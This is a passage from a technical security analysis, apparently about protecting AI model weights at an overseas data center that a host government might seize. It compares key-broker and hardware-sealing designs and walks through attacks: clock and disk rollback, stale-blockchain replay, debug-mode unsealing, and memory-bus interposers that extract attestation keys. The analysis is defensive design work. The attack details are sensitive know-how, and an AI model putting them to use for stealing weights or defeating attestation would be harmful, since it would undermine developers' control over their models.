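The weak point is that a single event, such as a site-wide power failure or a bad software update, can stop every broker at once. In the C8s design, losing all replicas destroys the signing key, and someone has to set up a fresh CDS. With Contrast, the owner has to supply the seed again. But a broker needs far less electricity than a hall of GPUs, so a host that understands the design can put one on its own battery and generator to keep it running when the rest of the site loses power.

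### Sealed to the broker's disk

Edgeless Systems has another product, MarbleRun, whose Coordinator saves its state to disk in sealed form. The company's *Recovering the Coordinator* says that the Coordinator needs outside help only if it fails to unseal that state. An owner can require several people to approve such a recovery, each with a separate key. Their approval isn't needed when the Coordinator restarts normally on its own machine, so after a site-wide power failure the host can switch on the Coordinator and then everything else without them.

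dstack's broker, dstack-kms, probably belongs here too. In Phala's *KMS and Key Delivery*, the broker runs in its own CVM. An administrator triggers a one-time setup that generates its root keys, and the broker then restarts into normal operation. No step in that procedure re-enters the keys, so they must survive a restart on disk. They presumably rest on a key from the machine's own hardware, which "Keys sealed to each machine's hardware" takes up, because dstack-kms can hardly fetch its own disk key from itself.

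Sealing alone ties the root secret to one machine, so the secret is lost if that machine breaks. Phala's design documents describe dstack-kms as a peer-to-peer network of nodes that derive secrets. At a site with several such nodes, replication protects the root secret if a machine breaks, and sealed storage protects it if the power fails. Of the arrangements that run entirely as software in CVMs, this combination would let a seized site keep operating the longest.

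### In an on-site hardware security module

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them on request without revealing them. It is a good place to protect a root secret from copying, but the host may not need a copy if it can ask the HSM to use the secret.

Apache CloudStack's *Key Management System (KMS)* describes a typical arrangement. CloudStack, a program for running private clouds, keeps a master key in the HSM and stores its data keys encrypted with that key. It logs in to the HSM with a PIN, which it stores encrypted in its own settings. If a broker works like this, the HSM still holds the root secret after a power failure, the broker recovers the PIN by itself, and machines start booting again. If a person must type the PIN after every restart, the outcome depends on who and where that person is, as it does for a secret held in memory.

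The PIN needs as much protection as the root secret. A conventional HSM accepts commands from anyone who logs in and does not check attestation. A host with the PIN could connect its own computer, submit the wrapped weight key and get the readable key back, even though the root secret never left the device. To prevent this, the developer has to keep the PIN inside the broker's CVM, or use an HSM that verifies attestation before it unwraps anything.

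### Nowhere on site

The broker can also be local while the keys stay abroad. Asad and colleagues describe two ways for their CDS to deliver a secret, such as a weight key, without storing it.

In *wrapped brokering*, which they recommend, the CDS checks a machine's attestation and forwards it to a service that the key's owner runs. That service checks the attestation again, encrypts the key to the machine's public key and returns the ciphertext, which the CDS passes along but can't read. In *direct brokering*, the owner's key service verifies the CDS itself, then releases the readable key to the CDS, which sends it to the machine. The key is therefore briefly in the CDS's protected memory during each delivery. An attacker already inside the CDS could read it then, but couldn't recover keys from earlier deliveries.

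If the owner's service is overseas, both modes behave like the overseas design when the connection is cut. The CDS can still recognize approved machines and issue them certificates, but it has no weight key to give them, and neither would a new CDS. If the owner's service is on site, the site belongs in another row of the table, depending on where the service keeps its root secret. A cache added to the CDS to save time would also put the site in another row, so a reviewer should check for one.

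### What the host can boot with one surviving broker

In every row where the root secret remains usable, the host can boot the developer's approved software on any machine that passes the policy, even one that has never held the weight key. That machine could be a spare from the storeroom or a server from another data center, as long as its chips are genuine and its firmware is acceptable. Phala's *TEEs Secured by Ethereum* lists it as an advantage that an application can migrate to new hardware and derive the same key again. This is useful to a cloud customer, but after a seizure it lets the host replace lost machines and even expand the fleet.

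The host can also extend the broker to another site if running replicas accept any new replica with the right measurement. It can start a replica on a suitable machine in another city and connect the two sites over its own network. The root secret then exists in both buildings, so destroying or retaking the first no longer ends the host's access.

A policy can prevent both kinds of growth by naming the permitted machines. As in the overseas design, the developer could use the platform identifier in Intel's evidence. Here it would restrict both the workloads and the broker replicas to a fixed list of machines. Each permanently broken server would then be a real loss to the host. The list must be in force before the cut, and it makes replacing a dead server slower in normal times because the developer has to approve the new one.

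### Why revocation doesn't arrive

Once the connection to the facility is cut, the broker continues to apply the last policy it received. A developer that learns of a seizure can't then stop the broker from releasing keys. Removing the software's measurement or the site's machines from the approved list, or deleting the wrapped weight key, would require a message that the broker can no longer receive.

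Short-lived permissions don't solve this if the service that renews them is also in the building. Certificates in C8s last for hours. To renew one, a machine must attest again, and the CDS checks it against the current approved list. Asad and colleagues write that there is "no separate revocation channel to operate or to fail", but the list is still updated over a channel that the host can block. If it does, the CDS will keep renewing certificates against an increasingly outdated list. While the link is up, the developer can confirm that a change has arrived, because the CDS reports its active list and the one before it.

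Signing the policy stops the host from writing its own, but a signature doesn't show that a policy is the newest. According to Edgeless Systems' documentation, an older version of Contrast keeps its policy history in plain text on a disk and signs it with a key derived from the seed. A host could copy the disk in March and restore it in June, and the signatures would still be valid. If a broker reloads its policy from disk after a restart, the rollback may restore approval for software that the developer withdrew because of a security hole. If the hole lets the host read a CVM's memory, the rollback turns ability (b) into ability (c). A live replica that remembers the newer policy could detect the rollback, but a lone broker with sealed storage has nothing to compare the disk with.

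*Secrets & recovery* says that workload secrets stay the same when the policy changes, which makes this problem worse. An old approved image that gets past the policy check therefore receives the same *W* and can open the current copy of the weight key if it uses the same identifier. A developer that withdraws software for security reasons should re-encrypt the weights under a new key and give the new software a new identifier.

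### An old view of the blockchain

dstack has an optional feature that could, in principle, get a revocation past the host. The list of approved measurements can live in a smart contract, a program on a public blockchain. Before releasing a key, dstack-kms reads the contract and checks that the machine's measurement is still there. Lit Protocol, a live user of the system, has its list on a blockchain called Base, and the broker consults it at every CVM boot.

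This is attractive because the developer can remove the measurement remotely, without a link to the site. If the broker requires a recent state of the blockchain, the host must either let the removal through or leave the broker without a recent state, and nothing new boots in either case.

The host's best response is to show the broker an old blockchain state from before the removal. Whether this works depends on how the broker reads the blockchain, and Phala's *Run a dstack-kms CVM on GCP* describes two options. With *direct RPC*, the broker queries a server and accepts the answer without checking it. An encrypted connection to a server that the host doesn't control would prevent forgery, but only if the broker has the right address. zkSecurity found that the host could alter some of dstack's configuration files without changing the measurement, and could replace an application's encrypted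 environment variables with its own. Phala argued that measuring those files was unnecessary, and planned an authentication mechanism for the variables. If the broker got the server's address by either route, the host could substitute its own server and present last month's list. The server could also send a forged list that includes the host's own software, and the host would then get the keys in readable form.

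The other option is Helios, a light client, which is a small program that checks the blockchain's state itself. Marlin's *Run Helios client inside oyster from altair checkpoint* describes how it starts from a trusted checkpoint and verifies what it reads with cryptographic proofs. The host can no longer invent an approval, but it can still withhold new blocks or replay old ones. *The Forking Way* (2025), a study of systems that combine blockchains with protected hardware, explains that the untrusted host controls what goes in and out, and that the hardware does not guarantee freshness. The related work *What are TEE-based Blokchains?* says that replaying a blockchain's transactions can prevent rollback if the program retrieves the entire history. However, a host that controls the network can cut that history short.

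*Golden source of TEE collateral*, a discussion on the Flashbots forum, suggests running a full blockchain node inside protected hardware to supply the latest block. This protects the node from tampering, but in a seized building its blocks also arrive over the host's network. The broker can still check the date on the newest block and refuse to release keys if the block is hours old, but to do this it needs to know the current time.

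The blockchain has two practical drawbacks as an emergency brake. The first is the *timelock* that Phala recommends, which delays every change to the contract so that nobody can loosen the rules in secret. Phala's *Deploy On-chain KMS Smart Contracts* describes the delay as applying to all operations reserved for the owner, which appears to include removing a measurement. The developer would have to schedule the removal and wait before executing it, while the host continued to boot machines. A contract for this purpose should delay approvals but let removals through at once. The second drawback is that zkSecurity left dstack-kms's own procedures for a further audit, which a developer relying on them would want done.

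### Does expiring collateral stop the broker?

A broker can't verify attestation without collateral, and collateral expires. It would be convenient if an isolated broker stopped automatically when that happened.

Intel's guide for its TDX processors sets the period at 30 days from download. Each item has a field called nextUpdate, which verifiers should treat as the expiry date. Auditors at zkSecurity published an example, a list of revoked processor certificates that Intel issued on June 12, 2025, with the next update due on July 12. If the cut had come on June 20, a strict broker with that list would have kept releasing keys for 22 days and then stopped.

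The time left depends on how often the cache that holds the collateral refreshes. If it refreshes daily, the broker has 29 or 30 days from the cut. If it refreshes only on expiry, the broker has 15 days on average, though a host that plans its seizure can refresh the cache the night before. Other parts have their own expiry dates, and the deadline is the earliest date that the verifier enforces. In May 2025, for example, a customer posting as jun_kimura_dc on Intel's forum discussed a certificate for signing firmware status that was due to expire on May 21, and Intel issued a replacement. AMD and NVIDIA set their own validity periods, so a reviewer of a server with an AMD processor and NVIDIA GPUs has to check the dates in both vendors' data.

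Verifiers differ in what they enforce. NVIDIA's template includes a test with expired collateral, which must end in refusal. The blockchain network Oasis has published verification code that reads Intel's expiry date but rejects firmware data based on an age limit in its own policy. A generous limit would keep old data acceptable for longer than Intel intended. Until the 2025 audit, dstack's verification library didn't check revocation lists. In Red Hat's instructions for IBM mainframes, an administrator downloads the revocation lists by hand and copies them to the broker's storage as files, so even in peacetime the lists don't change until someone replaces them.

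Local caches are meant to make the broker less dependent on the vendor. Intel's *API Specification for PCCS* describes Intel's reference cache, which answers from its own database when it has the record. If the record is missing, it asks Intel in one mode and returns an error in the others. Intel says operators can hold back new collateral until the old data expires, which gives them time to install security updates. The host can use the same delay to hide problems with its chips. Information about those problems may already be late when it reaches the cache, because customers can choose between "early" and "standard" collateral, which are 12 months apart, according to Scott_R_Intel in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*.

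The host can probably get new collateral, although all of this assumes it can't. The cut separates the site from the developer but not from Intel, and the zkSecurity auditors downloaded the revocation list with a one-line command and no password. Intel signs the data, so the broker can verify it no matter who delivers it, and the host could bring it in on a USB stick every month. Expiring collateral stops an isolated broker only if the vendor also stops supplying the host, or if the new data revokes the site's own processors. In the second case, the host would rather keep the old data and change the date.

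### Who sets the broker's clock

A CVM normally takes its starting time from the host, then corrects it over a network that the host also controls. dstack's system image includes a clock-synchronization program, and zkSecurity lists "secure_time" as an optional setting for each application. Authenticated time prevents the host from forging a time server's answers, but the CVM still can't reach the server if the connection is cut. Recent processors can give a CVM a counter that the host cannot alter, but it measures only the time since boot, not the date.

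So a broker that has been running since before the cut may have a fairly accurate date, but one that has just restarted has only the date the host gives it. With a sealed root secret, the host can easily exploit this. On July 13, when the list from the example has expired, the host restarts the broker and sets the clock to June 14, which makes the list valid for another 28 days. Writing the latest known time to disk doesn't help, because the host can restore an older copy of the disk. If the broker also reads a blockchain, the host can replay blocks from mid-June, whose dates will match the clock.

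If the root secret is kept only in memory, the host has to restart the brokers one at a time, because a restarted broker must get the secret from a running one. Suppose brokers A and B are running on July 10, and the host restarts B with the date set to June 14. The collateral is still valid for two days by A's clock, so A verifies B's evidence and sends it the root secret. The host then restarts A with the same false date, and B sends the secret back. Both brokers will now accept the collateral for four more weeks, and the host can repeat the procedure as long as it keeps one of them running.

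The developer can block this version by making a running broker compare clocks with a new one before passing on the secret. A would detect that B was 26 days behind and refuse. Both would then reach July 12 on time, and the releases would stop unless the host had newer collateral that it was willing to use. The same comparison would protect a deadline written into the policy itself, which, unlike Intel's collateral, only the developer can renew.

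## Keys sealed to each machine's hardware

In the hardware-sealed design, a machine needs a broker only for its first boot. After that, it unseals its own copy of the weight key, so it can reboot even when the international link is down, but the developer can no longer refuse a reboot.

### One release, then any number of boots

Suppose machine A arrives at the site at the end of February.

1. On March 1, its CVM starts for the first time, goes through the full exchange with the overseas broker and receives the weight key *K*.
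2. The CVM obtains a sealing key $S_A$ from the hardware and writes

$$c_A = \mathrm{Enc}_{S_A}(K)$$

   to the local disk. The file is about 60 bytes long: the 32-byte key plus the extra data that lets the CVM detect tampering.
3. On March 2, the operator restarts the machine, which erases *K* and $S_A$ from memory. The new CVM asks the hardware for a sealing key, gets the same $S_A$ and opens $c_A$.
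4. The CVM decrypts the weights and loads them. No message has left the building.

Machine B goes through the same steps and produces its own file, $c_B$. A site with 1,000 machines therefore has 1,000 sealed files, each useful only on its own machine.

The broker can't detect whether a CVM seals *K* after receiving it, so a caching feature in the approved software can turn an overseas design into a sealed one.

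### What goes into a sealing key

The earlier formula for a sealing key had two inputs, the chip's built-in secret *u* and the software's measurement *m*. Processors usually add a third:

$$S = \mathrm{KDF}(u, m, f)$$

Here *f* is the security version number of the processor's firmware, which the vendor raises when it fixes a vulnerability. The key depends on *f*, so old firmware can't derive keys for newer versions. Otherwise, a host could reinstall old firmware with a known flaw and use it to open a file that the machine sealed after the fix. Newer firmware can often derive older keys, so that an update doesn't make every existing file unreadable.

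Vendors differ in what counts as *m*, and in how much they leave to the software.

**Intel SGX.** Software Guard Extensions protects a single program, called an *enclave*, instead of a whole virtual machine. Flashbots' *Flashwares i*, a primer from a blockchain research company, describes it as one of the first widely available technologies with a full set of protections, including sealing. An enclave requests its sealing key with the EGETKEY processor instruction, which can tie the key to either of two identities. MRENCLAVE is a hash of the enclave's exact code and starting data, so changing one byte changes the key. MRSIGNER is a hash of the enclave signer's public key, so the sealing key stays the same after an update signed by the same developer. In Oasis' *seal.rs*, for example, the caller passes in the choice of identity as a policy, along with the data to seal.

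Sealing to the signer saves a trip abroad at every software update, but it gives the host more programs to try after a cut. Any enclave that the developer signed with the same key and product number could open the file, perhaps including an old debugging tool. The enclave's security version number limits this only if the developer raises it over time, because an enclave can't get the key for a version above its own.

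**AMD SEV-SNP.** A CVM requests a derived key from the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip. The request specifies which of these optional inputs to mix into the key: the launch measurement, the guest policy, identifiers for the image, and the security versions of the guest and the firmware. If the request omits the measurement, any other CVM on that chip can get the same key, including one that the host wrote. The request should also include the guest policy, because it records whether the host may debug the CVM and read its memory.

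The request also specifies a root secret, which is either a key unique to the chip or a secret from the helper program that manages migration. A key derived from the helper program's secret can move with the virtual machine to another server, so the hardware-sealed design requires the chip's key. The chip's key depends on the firmware version, so it is safest to assume that a firmware update may change the sealing key even if the request leaves the version out.

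**TPM.** A Trusted Platform Module is a security chip on the motherboard, or equivalent firmware inside the processor. As a machine boots, each piece of software hashes the next before starting it and sends the hash *h* to the TPM, which updates one of its platform configuration registers (PCRs):

$$\mathrm{PCR}_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{H}(\mathrm{PCR}_{\text{old}}, h)$$

Software can't write a chosen value into these PCRs, so the only practical way to reach a given value is to boot the same components in the same order. The TPM opens a sealed file only if the PCRs match the values specified in the file. Since the decryption key doesn't change, the developer can also write a policy that accepts any PCR values it signs later, so updates don't require a new key release from overseas. If the TPM is a separate chip, the host may be able to replace the processor without losing access to the file.

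Sealing a weight key to a TPM is awkward, though. The physical TPM measures how the host's machine booted, not what runs inside the CVM. A virtual TPM can measure the CVM, but if the host's software emulates it, the host can read its secrets. Running the virtual TPM inside protected memory prevents this, but it then needs somewhere safe to keep its own secrets between boots.

### What Intel TDX offers

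A TDX CVM has five measurement registers of 48 bytes each. MRTD holds a hash of the CVM's initial contents, and RTMR0 to RTMR3 work like PCRs, recording what happens after the start. The CVM can include all five in an attestation, but Intel has not published a working way for it to derive a sealing key from them.

TDX reportedly dropped sealing because it was too easy to abuse. In *Evaluate alternatives to gramine-sealing-key-provider*, a design discussion for the NEAR blockchain, pbeza writes that this happened after people identified several possible replay attacks. Flashbots' *Loose SEAL* gives a similar reason but labels it a guess.

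Intel's documents don't settle whether TDX dropped sealing. The base specification from Intel (2025) lists the functions a CVM can call, and none returns a sealing key. The May 2026 edition doesn't list one either. This is weak evidence, because the 2025 list also omits a memory-release function that has its own section in the same specification. No Intel document appears to explain the absence or describe an earlier version of TDX that could seal. "Dropped" may just mean that SGX had the feature and TDX launched without it.

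TDX may gain native sealing. Cocoon's *Persistent Key Derivation (Seal Protocol)*, from Telegram's network for running AI models in CVMs, describes native sealing as expected in TDX 2.0 through a function called TDG.MR.KEY.GET. A draft specification from Intel (2026) lists a structure named TDKEYREQUEST, whose name suggests it is the input to such a function. The draft also provides for CVMs with a signer identity and security version numbers, which SGX uses to seal to a signer. However, Intel's documentation index describes TDX 2.0 as an extension for protected device connections and doesn't mention sealing. A developer that rules out sealing today because the site runs TDX should check again after each major TDX update.

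### Borrowing a key from SGX

Flashbots' approach uses SGX, which every processor with TDX also has. Intel doesn't support running an SGX enclave inside a TDX CVM, but the host can run one on the same machine. The enclave can seal data to the machine's hardware, so it can derive a key for the CVM.

dstack, the platform whose broker appears in "A key broker inside the facility", offers this as an alternative to a broker. Phala calls it the local key provider. It builds on Flashbots' design, in which a boot goes as follows:

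1. The CVM generates a key pair, *pk* and *sk*, and obtains a signed TDX attestation that contains *pk* and its measurements.
2. It sends the attestation to the enclave over a local connection. The host carries the message but can't alter it without breaking the signature.
3. The enclave verifies the attestation. It then produces one of its own and compares the platform identifier (PPID) in the two. If they differ, the request came from another machine and the enclave refuses it.
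4. The enclave gets its own sealing key *q* from the chip and computes the CVM's key. In dstack's version this is

$$S = \mathrm{SHA256}(q \,\|\, \mathrm{MRTD} \,\|\, \mathrm{RTMR0} \,\|\, \mathrm{RTMR1} \,\|\, \mathrm{RTMR2} \,\|\, \mathrm{RTMR3})$$

   where ‖ means joining the values end to end.
5. The enclave encrypts *S* to *pk* and returns it, together with an attestation that contains a hash of the ciphertext.
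6. The CVM verifies the enclave's attestation, checks the hash and uses *sk* to recover *S*. It can then open its encrypted disk, where it keeps *K*.

The six inputs in step 4 are:

- *q*, 16 bytes, which depends on the chip's secret, the enclave's identity and the processor's firmware version. It is the only secret input.
- MRTD, which covers the CVM's virtual firmware, the first code it runs.
- RTMR0, which covers the virtual hardware, such as the number of processors and the amount of memory.
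- RTMR1, which covers the operating system's kernel.
- RTMR2, which covers the kernel's startup options and initial file system.
- RTMR3, which covers the application, including a hash of its configuration.

The enclave stores nothing between boots, because the same 256 bytes of input always give the same *S*. A small change, such as giving the CVM more memory, is enough to lose *S* because it alters RTMR0.

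Two of the checks deserve a reviewer's attention. In step 6, the CVM must compare the enclave's measurement with an expected value. Otherwise the host could run its own enclave at the first boot and supply an *S* it already knows. The CVM would seal *K* under that key, and the host could read *K* from the disk, which is ability (c). In step 3, the enclave must verify the attestation properly. This verification is "configurable", according to the description of the published code, Flashbots' *Gramine Sealing Key Provider*. If it were switched off, the host could send made-up measurements with its own *pk* and receive *S* directly.

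The formula leaves out the CVM's attributes, which TDX reports separately from the five registers. One attribute marks a CVM as debuggable, and Intel gives the host a function for reading a debuggable CVM's private memory. The approved image has the same MRTD and RTMRs with or without debug mode. Unless the enclave rejects debuggable CVMs in step 3, the host can start the approved image in debug mode, let it unseal *K*, and read *K* from memory. I would want to see a test of this attack before trusting such a provider with model weights.

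This software is all immature. Flashbots calls Loose SEAL a proof of concept. pbeza says that Gramine, the tool that lets the key provider run as an enclave, has effectively lost its maintainers, and that probably nobody has audited the key provider. NEAR's developers already used the key provider for disk encryption, and pbeza suggested keeping it for now and replacing it after launch, perhaps with a full key broker running in protected hardware.

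### Loose SEAL and Cocoon

Loose SEAL, the original design, works only where the customer can place the confidential virtual machine and the enclave on the same physical machine, so Flashbots excludes ordinary cloud rentals. A dedicated facility can meet this requirement because its operator starts both.

Cocoon uses a simpler check to confirm that the CVM and the enclave share a processor. The CVM sends an unsigned TDX report with a message authentication code, a checksum made with a key that never leaves the processor. If the enclave can verify the code, the report came from the same chip. Gramine's *Attestation and Secret Provisioning* defines attestation between two protected programs on one physical machine as *local attestation*, and this check is a form of it. It takes about 1 millisecond, versus about 50 for a signed attestation, and the enclave needs no collateral.

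Cocoon also mixes in more:

$$S = \mathrm{SHA256}(q \,\|\, h_{\text{info}} \,\|\, h_{\text{tcb}} \,\|\, \mathrm{SHA256}(\text{name}))$$

The hash $h_{\text{info}}$ covers the measurements and the attributes, so a debuggable CVM gets a different key. The hash $h_{\text{tcb}}$ covers the version of the TDX module, the Intel software that manages CVMs on the processor. The name is a label, such as "worker-wallet", that lets one CVM derive separate keys for separate purposes.

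The extra inputs make Cocoon's key easier to lose, and Cocoon warns that if the processor fails, the key cannot be recovered. One remedy it suggests is a key known to the machines' owner. A developer who adds such a recovery key to a weight server has to make sure nobody in the host's country holds it.

| Method | What identifies the software | After a firmware update | After a processor replacement |
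|---|---|---|---|
| SGX | Exact program, or its signer | Still opens if the enclave requests the older key | Lost |
| SEV-SNP, chip key | The fields that the CVM selects | Depends on the request and the chip key's version | Lost |
| TPM | PCR values, or values the developer signs | Blocked if the update changes a required PCR and the developer hasn't signed the new value | May survive if the TPM is a separate chip |
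| dstack and Loose SEAL | MRTD and RTMR0 to RTMR3 | Survives a TDX module update; a change to the processor's own firmware can lose it | Lost |
| Cocoon | All measurements and attributes | Lost | Lost |

### Booting after the cut

On the morning after the cut, machine A boots exactly as it did on March 2. The host can still boot new instances, ability (b), on every machine that has already sealed a copy of *K*, and can restart those machines as often as it likes. After a site-wide power failure, the host loses only the time it takes to switch everything on again, and it doesn't need to keep a broker running on a battery.

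Unlike a host with an on-site broker, a host with sealed keys can't add machines after a cut. A server that never completed a first boot has no sealed file and can't get one unless the approved software can pass *K* from machine to machine. The developer therefore knows the maximum number of machines that could boot after a cut, because the overseas broker's log records every first release. If the host boots its idle machines just before the seizure, as it might in the overseas design, each of them gains a permanent sealed file.

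The SGX workaround also needs unexpired collateral at every boot, because the CVM has to verify the enclave's signed attestation. The host can get around the expiry by supplying newer collateral or reporting a false date, as it can with an on-site broker. Sealing on SEV-SNP needs no collateral.

### How fast the capacity shrinks

In the overseas design, the host permanently loses an instance whenever a failure wipes a server's memory. With sealed keys, the host can repair the server and boot it again, provided the chip that holds the secret still works. Processors rarely fail. Meta attributed only 2 of the 419 interruptions in its Llama 3 training job to processors. The job ran on 2,048 servers for 54 days, which works out to about one processor failure per server every 150 years. Two failures are too few for a precise estimate, but even if the true rate were ten times higher, most of the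 machines would still have their keys after a decade.

GPUs would run out first. Meta put 58.7 percent of the interruptions, about 246, down to GPU problems. If every one of them had destroyed a GPU, the site would have lost about 10 percent of its GPUs a year. The host could move working GPUs from one server to another and keep half its capacity for nearly seven years, against six months for one-server instances in the overseas design. (Seven years is a long way to extrapolate from 54 days of data, and many GPU faults need only a reset, so the true figure could be quite different.)

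This assumes that the approved software accepts a replacement GPU without outside approval. The developer could instead have the CVM store the identities of its GPUs in the sealed file and reject any others. On the same figures, a server would then last about 450 days on average before losing a GPU it couldn't replace, and half the servers would be out of service after about 310 days. In normal times, every GPU swap would require a new key release from overseas.

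### Updates stop

Software updates shorten the life of a sealed key far more than hardware failures do. A new inference image has a new measurement, so it can't open the old file. Normally, the machine gets *K* from the overseas broker again and reseals it. If the developer has built in the step, the old image can instead verify the new one's attestation and hand over *K* before shutting down.

After the cut, the host stops updating and keeps everything the key depends on unchanged: the approved image and its settings, the virtual machine size, the processor firmware and, on TDX, the enclave that derives the key. A careful host backs all of these up, because an accidental firmware update could disable a whole row of servers.

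A frozen site stays exposed to every flaw that researchers find later. Here the host is the attacker, and it may be able to use an unpatched flaw to extract *K* from the protected memory. "What a seized site can attack without a time limit" covers this risk.

### Why deleting a sealed file doesn't revoke it

Suppose the operator makes a routine backup of the disks in May. In June, while the link is still up, the developer decides that the site should no longer be able to boot the model. It orders every CVM to delete its sealed file, and every CVM confirms the deletion. After the link is cut, the host restores machine A's disk from the May backup. The chip still has the same secret and the May image has the same measurement, so the sealed file opens.

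The same kind of rollback can bring back an on-site broker's old policy. Nothing in an ordinary sealed file shows whether a newer one exists. Oasis's sealing function, for example, encrypts the data with a random nonce but adds no version number or date, so a caller that needs to detect old files has to add its own check. Cocoon says its protocol prevents replay attacks. This is true of requests to the enclave, because each uses a new public key, but the protocol doesn't prevent the reuse of old files on the disk.

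Changing the weight key has the same limit. If the developer re-encrypts the weights under a new key *K*′ and seals *K*′ to every machine, the host can't open new models with *K*, but it can still restore the May disk, which holds the old weights encrypted under *K*. A developer should assume that every sealed file a machine has ever written remains usable for as long as the machine's chip works.

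The usual objection to sealing is replay, in which the host swaps the current sealed file for an old one. This is a serious problem for data that changes, such as an account balance. A weight key hardly changes, so a host with the current file gains little from an old one unless the developer has tried to withdraw access. The bigger problem after a seizure is that the machine can still unseal the key, as designed, without the developer's involvement.

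### What a hardware counter adds

A TPM has *monotonic counters*, which are numbers in protected hardware that can go up but never down. When the CVM seals *K*, it stores one counter's current value, *n*, in the file. At each boot, it accepts the file only if *n* equals the counter's value at that time, *C*. To withdraw the file, the developer orders the machine to raise *C* by one. Every copy with the old value then stops working, including the one in the May backup. The TPM can sign the new value, so the developer can check from abroad that the order took effect.

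The CVM must verify which TPM it is communicating with, because the host controls the connection between them and could connect a different TPM or replay an old reply. The developer can prevent this by storing the TPM's public key in the sealed file and requiring a signed reply to a fresh nonce. If the TPM breaks, the machine is then unusable until the developer releases *K* again. Old images must contain the check too, since the host can otherwise bypass it by restoring an image from before the developer added the check, along with a sealed file from the same time.

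Flashbots mentions another approach, citing the research protocol ROTE, in which a group of machines tracks the latest version of each member's sealed data. The group can replace a counter, but in a seized building the host controls every machine in it. *What are TEE-based Blokchains?* describes *timestamping*, which records the height and hash of a blockchain's latest block inside the sealed data. The CVM can then calculate how far the file lags behind the blockchain, as long as the host lets newer blocks through.

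While a developer still has a link to the machine, it can withdraw a key by ordering an increase in the counter, which it can't do by deleting files. Once the link is cut, the developer can't order an increase and the host has no reason to make one, so the file that was current at the cut still matches the counter and opens at every boot. To limit those boots, the hardware would have to raise the counter at each boot and stop at a fixed number, an arrangement covered in "Designs in between, and how to choose for a site".

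## What a seized site can attack without a time limit

A host that can boot the developer's approved software, ability (b), still can't read the weights. To read them, ability (c), it has to defeat the hardware, and the design affects how much time it has.

In the overseas design, a compromised machine can get the weight key *K* only while the developer is still releasing it. After that, the only readable copies are in loaded instances, so the host has to break into one before it loses power. With sealed keys, or with an on-site broker whose root secret survives, the host can boot a machine and bring *K* into its memory at any time. If no attack on the hardware is known yet, the host can wait until someone publishes one. If an attempt fails, the host only has to reboot the machine to try again.

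### How long the overseas design holds out

Loaded instances disappear over time, but a thief needs only one. Suppose *N* one-server instances fail independently, each after *T* days on average. The last one fails, on average, after

$$T\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

With 1,000 instances and *T* at the Llama 3 figure of 264 days, the last instance would be lost after 1,976 days, or more than five years. Half the capacity would be gone within six months, but the weights could stay in powered memory for much longer, as long as the site never lost power completely. If every crashed engine had to get *K* from overseas again, the last working instance would be lost after about 25 days at the crash rate NVIDIA observed. But a host that wants to steal the weights can pause a few instances, which keeps their software from crashing.

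A loaded instance is harder to attack than a machine the host can restart. Many of the attacks below require a device fitted to the server's memory, or altered firmware that takes effect at startup. Installing either normally means switching the server off, which erases the instance, so the host must have prepared the machine before its last key release.

An operator who plans a seizure could secretly compromise a server while the developer still trusts the site. An overseas broker would then send *K* to that server if its attestation looked healthy. No choice of key location protects against this attack.

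### Tapping the memory bus

The cheapest published attacks use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. Server processors encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext every time, so an attacker who watches the ciphertext can recognize repeated values and work out secrets from them. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel accepted this weaker encryption to raise the amount of memory it could protect from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

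In 2025, two groups published attacks on servers with DDR4, the older type of memory. In one, WireTap, the interposer reads memory traffic without altering it. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, explains that the researchers recovered the key that signs attestations on a server with Intel SGX, then forged attestations that a verifier couldn't distinguish from real ones. The attack equipment cost less than $1,000, SecurityWeek reports, and extracting the key took 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

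The Battering RAM interposer instead makes two addresses lead to the same physical memory location, which gives the attacker access to protected memory on servers with SGX or AMD's SEV-SNP. KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, says the device costs under 50 euros and the attacker needs only limited physical access to the motherboard. Intel and AMD had already released software fixes for an earlier attack by the same team, but the new device bypassed them.

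Neither attack reached Intel TDX, which runs on newer servers with DDR5 memory, but TEE.fail did. Chuang and colleagues built a DDR5 interposer from secondhand parts for less than $1,000, though earlier work had estimated that such equipment would cost around $170,000. They extracted the Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the keys that sign SGX and TDX attestations, from a fifth-generation Intel Xeon server whose security status was fully up to date. They could then sign any attestation they liked, for software running without protection on any computer. They also recovered signing keys from software running inside a CVM on AMD's Zen 5 processors, despite a newer AMD feature that hides a CVM's ciphertext from the host's software.

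One of their targets, Secret Network, closely resembles a group of on-site brokers. It is a blockchain for confidential applications whose validators all share one master key, and each keeps a copy inside an SGX enclave. The researchers extracted a private key from one node's enclave and used it to obtain the network's master key. A developer that replicates a broker to survive hardware failures likewise gives the host more machines from which to steal the same root secret.

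The latest memory attack, from September 2026, drops selected writes to memory. The processor then reads old data as if it were new, because its encryption verifies that data is genuine but not that it is current. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the attack on TDX, SGX and SEV-SNP servers with DDR5. It uses an interposer that works at full memory speed and that an attacker can install in minutes. The interposer costs less than $200 to build, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The attacker must also control the server's software.

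On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues forged attestations and switched a CVM into debug mode, which lets the host read the CVM's private memory. If the host can boot the approved software and let that software obtain *K*, the host may need only debug mode to read both *K* and the weights.

### Why the vendors haven't fixed it

Intel and AMD regard attacks of this kind as outside what their products promise. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its response to TEE.fail, says that it plans no mitigations. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) treats the attack as an extension of WireTap to newer processors, and keeps it out of scope as well. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not change the memory encryption of existing processors with a microcode update. (De Meulemeester and colleagues coordinated the disclosure of DDRop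 with both companies.)

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, explains that the design is meant to protect against the company running the server's software but assumes that the company hosting the hardware won't attack it physically. In most clouds these are the same company. The assumption makes sense for an ordinary cloud, but after a seizure the host would be the attacker, so it would no longer be safe to rely on.

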